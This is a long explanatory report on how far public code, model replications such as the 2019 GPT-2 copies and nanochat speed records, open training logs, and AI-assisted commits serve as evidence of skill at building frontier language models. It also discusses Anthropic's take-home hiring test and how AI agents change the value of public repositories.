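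A repository's contribution history shows what each person wrote. For instance, the release notes in EleutherAI's *lm-evaluation-harness* credit users who helped connect the harness to models that companies offer over the internet, and a reader can look up those users' changes. Without such a history, a team project's success is only weak evidence of any one member's expertise.

Even a complete commit history doesn't show where a project's ideas came from. Nanda says that TransformerLens's main features were heavily influenced by Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah built. Someone who counted changes to the TransformerLens repository could easily give Elhage and Olah no credit.

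Projects also change maintainers. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain TransformerLens, so version 3 is better evidence of their skill than of Nanda's. In May 2026 Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted the results to look independent of any AI company. Versions of Petri from before the transfer are better evidence of the original team's skill than later ones.

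### Engineering around other people's models

A sceptic could accept that all this software is good and still object that it is engineering around models that other people trained. Researchers use TransformerLens to examine the internals of existing models, and Inspect, the harness and Petri to test them. Even RLHF usually starts from a pretrained model. Someone could learn a model's faults very well through this kind of work without being able to design a model themselves.

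This is mostly right about the tools, but the usual reply is that many safety researchers have also worked on frontier models inside laboratories, where outsiders can't see the code. Tom Brown, for example, worked on the 2017 paper and went on to be the first author of the GPT-3 paper. His coauthor Dario Amodei was a senior research leader at OpenAI when it built GPT-3, and now runs Anthropic. Christiano, another coauthor, came from theory, with a doctorate in the mathematics of learning, and eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021). In the argument about RLHF's impact, one commenter thought the best case against safety-minded researchers was that they had helped to train language models in the first place.

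The reply is convincing for people whose work on a frontier model is on record, such as Brown. It is much less convincing for the rest of the field. Someone who joined a laboratory to write tests may never have worked on a pretraining run, and Brown's experience doesn't show what researchers outside the laboratories can do. The evidence is also of a different kind, because it consists of author lists and job titles that outsiders have to take largely on trust.

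The objection also matters less for some claims than for others. Nanda points out that many important problems in interpretability need only a small model and a free online notebook, so a researcher who works on them has no reason to train a large one. Years of studying the internals of existing models are more relevant than pretraining experience to claims about how those models behave. But a lack of pretraining experience is a real gap when a researcher makes claims about how to train a frontier model safely, and building another testing tool would do little to fill it.

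## Does releasing or replicating a model show that someone could build a frontier one?

Training a language model from scratch is much closer to frontier work than building a tool to test one, and a few people have done it in public with very little money. Two of the earliest attempts followed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI held back the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared people would use it for things like spam and fake news. Outsiders had the paper and a smaller version but neither the training code nor the data, so rebuilding the full model was a test of skill.

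### Two copies of GPT-2

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich when he announced a copy of GPT-2 in June 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it. He trained the model for about a week on his main machine, a "pod" of specialised AI chips (TPUs) lent by Google. Renting a similar machine would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. He published his code and planned to release the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

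Leahy had never used TPUs or a transformer before, and getting the code to run took persistence. His program once worked on one TPU but crashed on two. According to Google's documentation, he only had to supply a list of TPUs. After hours of looking for a mistake in his own code, he read Google's and found that nobody had written that feature.

Leahy put much less effort into measuring the model. He admits in his *Addendum* that he had let test text mix with training text, used metrics whose math he didn't understand, and published samples from a model only halfway through training. He had assumed his copy matched the original because he had as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed the paper closely.

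OpenAI then helped him test it properly. The scores below are perplexities, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word) are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The middle column comes from OpenAI's original paper.

| Test text | OpenAI's full GPT-2 | OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
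| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 29.41 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages) | 8.63 | 35.13 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 65.85 | 202.29 |

Leahy's model did worse on all three than a model less than a tenth of its size. He blamed differences in his training setup. OpenAI had not published all its settings, so he guessed some of them, and he used a different algorithm to adjust the weights because the usual one needed too much memory. He believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix, but he stopped there, so nobody knows whether he was right.

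By then many people had argued about whether Leahy should release the model, treating it as if it were as good as OpenAI's. One forum writer who collected the arguments admitted forming most of their own views while believing this. Leahy decided not to release the weights, which he described as a mostly symbolic gesture to encourage cooperation before somebody made a copy that worked. A sceptic suspected that he was saving face, but Leahy had linked to the model's bad scores in the first paragraph of his explanation.

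Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of GPT-2 that August. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, the computing was worth about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google again provided it. Their model's perplexity was similar to that of OpenAI's model on most datasets. The students had never worked on language modelling before, and they concluded that many others could do the same. Their result was also an argument against OpenAI's policy, because withholding a model achieves little if many people can rebuild it.

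When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it acknowledged that "motivated actors can replicate language models" without its help. A survey by Cornell University researchers gave it another reason to stop worrying, because people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 they gave a version half the size that was already public.

The students started from the code of Grover, a similar model that researchers in Seattle had already trained, and kept nearly all its settings. Leahy had to guess at these settings, which may be why he failed, although the two projects also used different data. OpenGPT-2 is therefore good evidence that its makers could adapt a working system and check the result, but much weaker evidence that they could have built Grover.

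The two projects also show why code that runs is weaker evidence than a measured result. A mistake in most software causes a crash or an obviously wrong answer, but a training program with a mistake often still finishes and produces readable text, even though the model has learned less. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of able people and 50% of less able people could get a training program to finish, while 60% and 5% could match the original model's scores. The likelihood ratio would be 1.8 for finishing the run and 12 for matching the scores.

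### GPT-2 for $40

Leahy later did much better work. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Leo Gao and Sid Black, hoping to replicate GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. The group released models with 2.7 billion weights in March 2021, 6 billion in June 2021 and 20 billion in February 2022, along with test scores that other people could check. Dismissing Leahy's ability because of the 2019 copy would therefore have been too hasty. But these were team projects, and the 6-billion-weight model, GPT-J, was mainly the work of Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, so it is weak evidence of Leahy's own skill.

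EleutherAI never reached 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3. It trained its 20-billion-parameter model on 96 graphics chips (GPUs), and GPT-3 was more than a year and a half old by the time that model was finished. The group later concentrated on models for research. Its Pythia series, from 2023, has 16 models in a range of sizes, each with 154 copies saved at different points in training so that researchers can study how a model learns.

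Meanwhile, training a model as good as GPT-2 became very cheap. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, runs nanochat, a small open project for training a chatbot. In a post quoted in January 2026 by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, Karpathy estimated that training the original GPT-2 took 168 hours and cost about $43,000. Nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests, in 3.04 hours for about $73 on a single machine with eight GPUs. The cost fell nearly 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. A model that matches GPT-2 on CORE may still be worse at something else.

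nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* lists two more records in the following week, one from using less precise numbers in the calculations and one from processing more text at each step. By 14 March the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises repositories. At the same hourly price, that comes to about $40.

Karpathy's code also led to a contest to train the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The time fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to about 3 minutes by January 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a further cut to 2 minutes 20 seconds, and notes that many of the latest improvements had appeared only in the contest's repository. By March 2026 the record was under 90 seconds.

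A GPT-2 copy is therefore weaker evidence of expertise than it was in 2019, when making one took either good judgement about undocumented settings or somebody else's working code. In 2026 a person can rent a machine, run nanochat's script and have a model in a few hours. Almost anyone who can program could do this, so it is little evidence that someone could build a frontier model (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

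Speed records are different, because competitors have already tried the obvious changes. Even so, records vary in how much expertise they show. One contributor made training 30% faster mostly by switching to a newly released library. Another record introduced Muon, a new way to adjust a model's weights, which Chinese companies later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2. Keller Jordan, Muon's main inventor, joined OpenAI at the end of 2024, and a collaborator said Muon got him the job. OpenAI could test the method on its own models, so it could be fairly confident in this evidence.

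Private individuals can now train models well beyond GPT-2. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes how Hugo Vergnes wrote the code in the evenings and trained a model with 3.8 billion weights in 43 hours. It scored 0.384 on CORE, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2. Vergnes reports both the scores and what went wrong, which helps readers judge the work. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, about 100,000 times as much as Vergnes's model.

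### What frontier training adds

Building a frontier model takes more than the same work with a larger budget, and the differences begin before training, with the choice of data. Developers collect trillions of tokens of text and discard much of it, including duplicates, advertisements and badly written pages. They also decide how much code, mathematics and foreign-language text to include. Both GPT-2 copies ran into this problem on a small scale, because OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data. Gokaslan and Cohen discarded every document shorter than 128 tokens, and later found out that OpenAI had kept documents as short as 40. A change of dataset also produced one of nanochat's speed records.

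Frontier companies rarely publish their training data. OLMo 3 is an exception among large models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released it in November 2025 with its data, code and intermediate versions. The institute's researchers chose about 6 trillion tokens for the main stage of training from a pool of about 9 trillion. Other people can inspect that choice and train a small model on a different mixture to see if it works better.

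Small models are also how developers plan large ones, since nobody can afford to test every idea at full size. They train many small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict a large run. The best-known example is from DeepMind, where Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for a paper in 2022. They estimated that

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

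where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. A model with a quarter of the weights and 1.4 trillion tokens takes about as much computing, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. DeepMind trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher. Until then, most companies had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used.

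Outsiders can do valuable work at this stage without a large computer. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, recovered DeepMind's data from a graph in the paper and found that the constants in the formula were wrong. Correcting the constants roughly halves the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, though Chinchilla is still predicted to perform better. This work was good evidence of research skill and required almost no computing.

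Someone who can correct the formula can't necessarily plan a frontier run. The constants depend on the data and the model's design, so each developer has to run its own experiments and decide how far to trust them. OpenAI reported that it predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A wrong prediction would have been very expensive, and few people have had to make one with so much at stake.

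The next difficulty is that a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Standard training methods store about 16 bytes for each weight, including the weight itself and running averages of past adjustments. For 175 billion weights, that is 2.8 trillion bytes, enough to fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before the model processes any text. Leahy ran out of memory for the same reason with only 1.5 billion weights, and solved the problem by changing the algorithm. A frontier developer has to divide the model among many chips, which then exchange results constantly. If the programmers divide it badly, thousands of expensive chips sit idle much of the time.

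In February 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released some of its software for training models: a library for moving data quickly between chips, a schedule that lets the chips calculate while they exchange data, and a file system that supplies them with training text. Engineers elsewhere can run these programs and measure their speed. The programs are better evidence of skill with large systems than the weights of DeepSeek's models, because weights don't show how efficiently DeepSeek trained them. But an outsider would still have to build the rest of the system and make the parts work together.

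Chips also break, and Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size trained in late 2021, is one of the best public records of how engineers cope. The run used 992 GPUs and took about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. At other times the loss shot up even though the hardware was fine. The engineers then returned to an earlier saved version, usually made the model learn more slowly, and watched to see if that worked. The finished model performed roughly as well as GPT-3, but the logbook is more informative about Meta's engineers because it records what they did when they didn't know what was wrong.

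Larger runs fail more often. Meta later trained the biggest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Some faults are also so rare that someone training on eight GPUs for a weekend may never see them, such as a bug that occurs once in several thousand steps. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team had several seemingly unrelated problems that turned out to come from one rare bug in the summation function of PyTorch, a widely used AI library.

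After pretraining, developers have to turn a predictor of text into a useful assistant. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. So even someone who could copy OpenAI's pretraining exactly would have a much weaker product unless they could also do the later training. OLMo 3's public record also covers this later training, including the example answers, comparisons between answers, and problems with checkable solutions that its developers used.

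OLMo 3 is probably the best public evidence that an organisation can do every stage of building a model, and it is far more relevant to frontier work than a copy of GPT-2. Its developers estimate that the larger version, with 32 billion weights, cost about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 GPUs. That is a small fraction of what GPT-4 cost years earlier, so OLMo 3 doesn't show how well the team would handle the failures and planning of a frontier run.

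### Tacit knowledge

Experience makes a large difference. In a discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, Altman asked members of the GPT-4.5 team how few people could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who led GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed five to ten. Building GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people. The company's better software explains part of the difference, but the team also knew which ideas worked and what was likely to go wrong.

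Some of that is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and which written instructions and code do not fully convey. For their 1995 study, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers. Although the physics was widely known, the designers said that computer programs could not replace a designer's judgement and that newcomers took years to acquire it from experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the designers all retired without training successors, the world would partly forget how to make nuclear weapons, and later designers would have to reinvent them.

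They also cited the history of nuclear weapons. Spies gave Soviet physicists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949. British scientists had worked on the American project, yet Britain's first test came in 1952. These delays are weaker evidence than they seem, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which takes years however good the designers are. Similarly, a shortage of chips can hide an AI developer's skill.

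An American experiment in the 1960s points in the other direction. The weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years, but they never had to build it. This was like publishing good code for a large training run without doing the run, and Leahy's copy of GPT-2 shows how much can go wrong after that.

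A later case resembles AI training more closely. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads. Workers followed the old process, but the material came out wrong. They found that modern purification was removing an impurity that the material needed. The original workers hadn't written this down because they never knew the impurity mattered. Similarly, a training setting can work for reasons nobody understands, and a team that copies a whole working system will copy that setting too. This would explain why inheriting Grover's settings was so useful.

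The nuclear analogy fails in some important ways, however. A weapons designer could learn from only a few full tests, and the United States has carried out none since 1992. Someone training a small language model sees the loss after every step and can try again the same afternoon, so beginners can teach themselves much of the craft, as Vergnes did. Know-how in AI is also easier to write down. Once an engineer discovers that a setting prevents a crash, anyone can copy that line of code, even without understanding it. Huang and colleagues, for example, listed more than 20 RLHF details that OpenAI's papers had left out or obscured.

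The analogy is strongest for work at the largest scale, where practice is expensive and only a few employers can offer it. Nobody can learn at home how a cluster of 16,000 GPUs fails. Someone who has spent a year maintaining one has know-how that would be very hard to get from logbooks, and a reference from a colleague who worked on it with them would be better evidence of that know-how than any public repository.

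Knowledge of how to build AI models also goes out of date much faster than knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still be a terrible weapon, but a perfect copy of GPT-3 is no longer close to the frontier. Anyone who claims to be able to build a frontier model is therefore claiming to be able to keep up with people who are improving their methods in private.

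### How far ahead is private work?

For several years outsiders could only guess how quickly those methods were improving. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to use such figures to agree on safety limits, though he acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing them gives competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's position. On 4 December Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that laboratories rarely share this kind of data.

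The figures are log-perplexities. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that a researcher calculates log-perplexity by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. OpenAI did this with text from its private code, which it had kept out of training. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

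Such small differences matter because a model that is slightly better at predicting text has usually found more of the structure behind it. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team relied on loss for this reason.

In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI's chart also includes an internal model with a lower loss than any of its released models.

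So OpenAI's pretraining had been improving at the new rate for about nine months before outsiders could see how much it had improved. During that time, someone who judged the frontier from public papers and code could have been badly wrong about it. This is a good reason to be careful with claims by outsiders, even excellent engineers, about what frontier companies can or can't do.

The data don't show how OpenAI made the jump. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI struggled for two years to train larger models, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. This explanation fits the timing well, though AI's growing help with research could also have contributed. Either way, the know-how that produced the jump is still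 inside the company.

The curve may also exaggerate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this. The sample of private code was small, and OpenAI's models have not always split text into tokens the same way, which affects the average.

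The curve has a more basic limitation, which is that it compares OpenAI only with itself. To learn how far ahead the company is, one would need scores for other developers' models on the same text. OpenAI could easily get some of these, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. It could run the best of these open-weight models on its private code, measure the loss per character because models divide text into tokens differently, and publish the results beside its own. Outsiders would then know how many months of OpenAI's progress separate the best open-weight models from OpenAI's.

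### The case that know-how spreads

People who think the gap is small usually point out that open-weight models keep catching up. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, and the leading ones, most of them Chinese, are still months, not years, behind. If frontier training depended heavily on secrets or on a few experienced people, developers on another continent with fewer advanced chips should have fallen much further behind.

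DeepSeek is the strongest example. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4o, and reported that the final training run had used 2,048 GPUs and would have cost about $5.6 million to rent. Its engineers said they never had to go back to an earlier version of the model because the loss suddenly rose. Meta's engineers had done so repeatedly with OPT-175B three years before. DeepSeek learned from published research, added its own ideas, and described many of them for others to use. Moonshot AI has caught up in a similar way. Its Kimi K3 model did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, in which AI agents competed in a version of the speed contest.

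Part of this catching up may come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, rather than from know-how. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later replied that it hadn't done so deliberately, though its training data included web pages containing text from OpenAI's models. A developer that depends on distillation can stay a few months behind for years without being able to take the lead.

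The three-month estimate also comes from an unusual period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, so most of its progress came from later stages of training. Competitors trying to match its pretraining therefore had a nearly fixed target. Since February 2026 that target has moved much faster. If, a year from now, open-weight developers are still only months behind, that will be much stronger evidence that the know-how spreads.

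Still, the past few years have shown that well-funded organisations can quickly learn to train such models, so the ability is probably not limited to three or four companies. But DeepSeek had thousands of GPUs, around 200 listed authors and earlier large models to learn from, so its success is very little evidence of what one person could do alone. Nor is it evidence that the many people who build products on DeepSeek's weights could train a model, because they can build those products without knowing how.

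## What does code show when AI can write it?

A person can now use an AI agent to publish a difficult program without knowing how to write it. Anthropic has unusually good evidence of how fast this change came, because it gave its own models the same test it gave applicants for engineering jobs.

### Anthropic's take-home test

Performance engineers make programs run faster on expensive chips. In late 2023, Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and needed more of them, but it had more promising applicants than it could interview, according to Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026). Hume, who helps lead the team, spent two weeks designing a take-home test for applicants.

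Applicants received a slow program for an imaginary chip, which Hume had simulated in Python. The program followed paths through tree-shaped data one step at a time, but the chip had several cores, which work like separate processors. The chip could also start different kinds of instruction in the same clock cycle, or apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Applicants rewrote the program to use these features and were scored on how few clock cycles it needed. They had four hours, worked unobserved, and could use AI, as they would in the job.

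The task required no knowledge of deep learning, which a good engineer can pick up later. The result didn't depend on a single clever idea, and even strong applicants still had improvements to make when time ran out, so the scores were well spread out.

More than 1,000 people have completed the test, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them. One early applicant scored far above the rest, joined the company, and soon found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with little other evidence of their skill. These cases suggest that the test predicted performance, but Hume, who designed it, selected them as successes. Hume doesn't report how well scores correlated with later work, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

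By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then wrote a faster program than almost any applicant had written in four hours. An average score was no longer informative, but an outstanding one still was because Opus 4 couldn't reach it. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the task from there, with new chip features and a two-hour limit.

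That version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded that the chip's memory could not supply data any faster. Most people conclude the same. When Hume told the model how few cycles were possible, it found the trick and matched the best human result after two hours. The person who achieved that result had also relied heavily on Claude.

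Hume published these scores for the second version's chip. A harness here is software that keeps a model working on a problem for a long time.

| Model and setting | Clock cycles |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in a harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours in a harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than 2 hours in a harness | 1,548 |
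| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in a harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

The best human result in two hours was also about 1,790. In January 2026, the best program written by a human with no time limit was still substantially faster than any of Claude's, but few applicants would spend weeks on a test for one job.

In Spence's terms, the test worked because a fast program was harder for weak engineers to produce than for strong ones. Once both could get one from Claude, Anthropic could learn almost nothing about their skill from the test.

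Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because the engineers use AI at work. Others suggested that applicants should have to beat Claude's unaided result by a wide margin. But people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude is far ahead, so an applicant might do best to let Claude do the work and just watch.

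Hume based the first replacement on one of the trickier problems in the real job, swapping the rows and columns of a block of data without several reads competing for the same part of memory. Opus 4.5 avoided the swap by reorganising the whole calculation, which Hume hadn't thought of. After Hume ruled that out, the model failed at first but succeeded with more time to think. Its training data probably contained plenty of help, because engineers have struggled with this problem on many kinds of chip.

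The second replacement is deliberately strange. Applicants solve puzzles like those in video games by Zachtronics, writing programs in a tiny language with as few instructions as they can. They get no tools for seeing what their program is doing, and have to decide whether to build some or ask AI to build them. Opus 4.5 did worse on these puzzles than Hume's colleagues, including people who had spent much less time on them than Hume.

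Hume regrets the change and writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Work-sample tests are useful largely because they resemble the work. Anthropic's performance engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, system design, and checking and simplifying code that Claude wrote, and the puzzles cover little of this. Early scores correlate well with the quality of applicants' past work, but this only compares one kind of evidence with another, and the comparison will become less useful as AI does more of applicants' work.

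Hume reports no results on the puzzles for models after Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, including Fable 5.2, so applicants may already be able to get good scores by using Claude. Anthropic also published the original test as an open challenge and asked anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code. By then Opus 4.5 had already reached 1,363 cycles with the improved harness, so beating 1,487 didn't prove that a person had found the improvements.

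### Commit histories

Readers of a public project know even less than Anthropic did, because they can't see how long the work took or which model helped. A commit history shows which account saved each change, but the account's owner may not have written the code. Robbes and colleagues found traces of AI agents in most of the recent projects they searched.

Some software estimates expertise directly from these histories, for example to choose a suitable person to review a change. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, examined a formula that scores how well a developer knows a file:

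score = 5.28 + 0.23 ln(1 + lines added) + 0.36 (if the developer created the file) − 0.29 ln(lines in the file) − 0.19 ln(1 + days since the developer's last change)

To estimate how much code people take from AI, Cury and Avelino found about 2,100 GitHub files in which programmers had left links to ChatGPT conversations. They compared the code in each conversation with the code in the file and estimated that the average share copied was 39%. They then recalculated the scores for 24 popular projects as if AI had written 39% of the lines developers added to some of the files.

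The affected scores fell by only about 0.13 on average, from 2.84 to 2.72, mostly because of the logarithm in the formula. Removing 39% of someone's lines lowers the score by about 0.23 × ln(1/0.61), or 0.11. If AI had written 90% of the lines, the loss would still be about 0.53. The formula also gives credit for creating a file and for changing it recently, and a person can do both by typing one instruction to an agent.

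These small losses still changed the estimates for whole projects. A project's "truck factor" is the number of developers who would have to leave before more than half of its files had no expert. Cury and Avelino calculated it 120 times, with AI affecting between 10% and 50% of the files. It changed in 87 cases, nearly always downwards. For Laravel, a popular tool for building websites, it fell from 212 to 173 when AI affected half of the files. An ordinary commit history would therefore overstate how many people understand a project.

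This was a simulation, and its exact numbers don't matter much. Cury and Avelino gave developers no credit for copied lines, which is too harsh on anyone who studied the code before using it. But their 39% comes from people who pasted code from a chat window in 2024 or earlier. People who let an agent edit their files directly probably write a much smaller share of the code themselves.

### Contributions that other people have to check

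A contributor who doesn't understand the code can often hide this in their own repository, but less easily from reviewers on someone else's project. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) covers 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people made with coding agents. It divides these people into two halves by their number of commits relative to the age of their GitHub account. Requests from the less experienced half changed 1.47 times as many files, received 4.52 times as many review comments, and took about five times as long to resolve. Projects accepted them 31% less often.

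Asdaque and colleagues read 15 of the most heavily reviewed requests from this half and found that the AI's code often looked correct but didn't suit the project. One contributor repeatedly adjusted time limits because the program kept timing out on the project's test machines. Another had trouble fitting a new feature to the project's privacy rules.

So people who use similar agents can get very different results, and acceptance by a demanding project is still better evidence than code in one's own repository. How much their results differ is less certain. Asdaque and colleagues admit that counting commits confuses activity with skill. The more active people may also have worked mostly on their own projects, where they could approve changes themselves. Their routine maintenance requests averaged 0.13 comments, so at least 87% received none.

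Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 78% said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The survey also asked about a pull request that reorganises code without changing what it does and has passed the automatic tests. About 52% of reviewers said they would be likely to accept it without further explanation if a person had written it, but only 20% if AI had. Rahman and colleagues consider this difference an upper limit on the effect of AI authorship, because the AI question always came second and was worded slightly differently.

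The survey also covered what makes a newcomer's AI-written request credible. About 82% of reviewers gave a lot of weight to a professional response to their feedback, and 81% to good evidence of testing. Only 23% gave a lot of weight to an active GitHub profile, which the employers in Marlow and Dabbish's 2013 interviews had looked at. This is what one would expect if profiles had lost value, but it doesn't directly measure any loss, because reviewers and employers want different things.

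Rahman and colleagues argue that AI has made it easy to produce a fluent description of a code change, but that responding well to feedback is still hard for someone who doesn't understand the change. Good responses may not remain a reliable sign of understanding, because a contributor can paste a reviewer's question into an agent and post the answer. A reviewer would learn more by asking about something that isn't in the code, such as why the contributor needs the change or how they noticed the problem.

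Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found policies about AI in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of those 118, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required some human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. Some projects refuse AI-written code because of worries about its origin or quality. Others accept it if the contributor understands it, tests it and agrees to maintain it.

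Disclosure rules would restore some information about who wrote the code if everyone obeyed them. But contributors have a reason not to disclose AI use, because reviewers demand more explanation for AI-written code. The lack of a disclosure is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the code. Projects can enforce responsibility more easily, because a reviewer can ask the contributor to explain the change or repair it later. This protects the project, but outsiders who read the history still can't tell who did the work. Rahman and colleagues suggest a record that would help outsiders more, listing what AI generated, what a person revised, which tests somebody ran and who will maintain the result.

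### How much a project is worth now

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, AI raises the share with a strong public project from 30% to 50% among the able candidates and from 3% to 25% among the others. The less able candidates gain much more in proportion because AI supplies the skill they lacked.

| | Before AI agents | With AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Able candidates with a strong project | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
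| Other candidates with a strong project | 24 of 800 | 200 of 800 |
| Likelihood ratio of finding a project | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of ability after finding one | 71% | 33% |
| Chance of ability after finding none | 15% | 14% |

Finding a project now raises the chance that a candidate is able from 20% to only about 33%. An employer also has more than three times as many projects to read and learns much less from each. Finding no project lowers the chance about as much as before, because half of the able candidates still have none.

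Employers could respond by expecting more. If 20% of able candidates can use AI to build something much more ambitious, but only 2% of the others can, such a project again has a likelihood ratio of 10. Some public code is therefore still useful evidence, but AI changes which projects are worth looking at. To use the harder standard, an employer has to know what current models can do without help, and Hume's test shows how soon that knowledge goes out of date.

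What people can produce with AI also depends on which model they use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. Two equally skilled people can therefore publish very different projects because one could afford a better model, and repositories rarely record which model was used.

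### What agents still do badly

Public work is most informative where agents still need a capable person. Research appears to be one such area. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two papers, but researchers who had worked on the same questions rejected both. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected technical errors to stop the agents.

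The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and close to those the human researchers had started with, but the agents went wrong when they tested them. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model and, when they didn't work, concluded that no such signal would. One of the original researchers called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unused. A second test on one of the questions, with a different model and different software, went wrong in much the same way.

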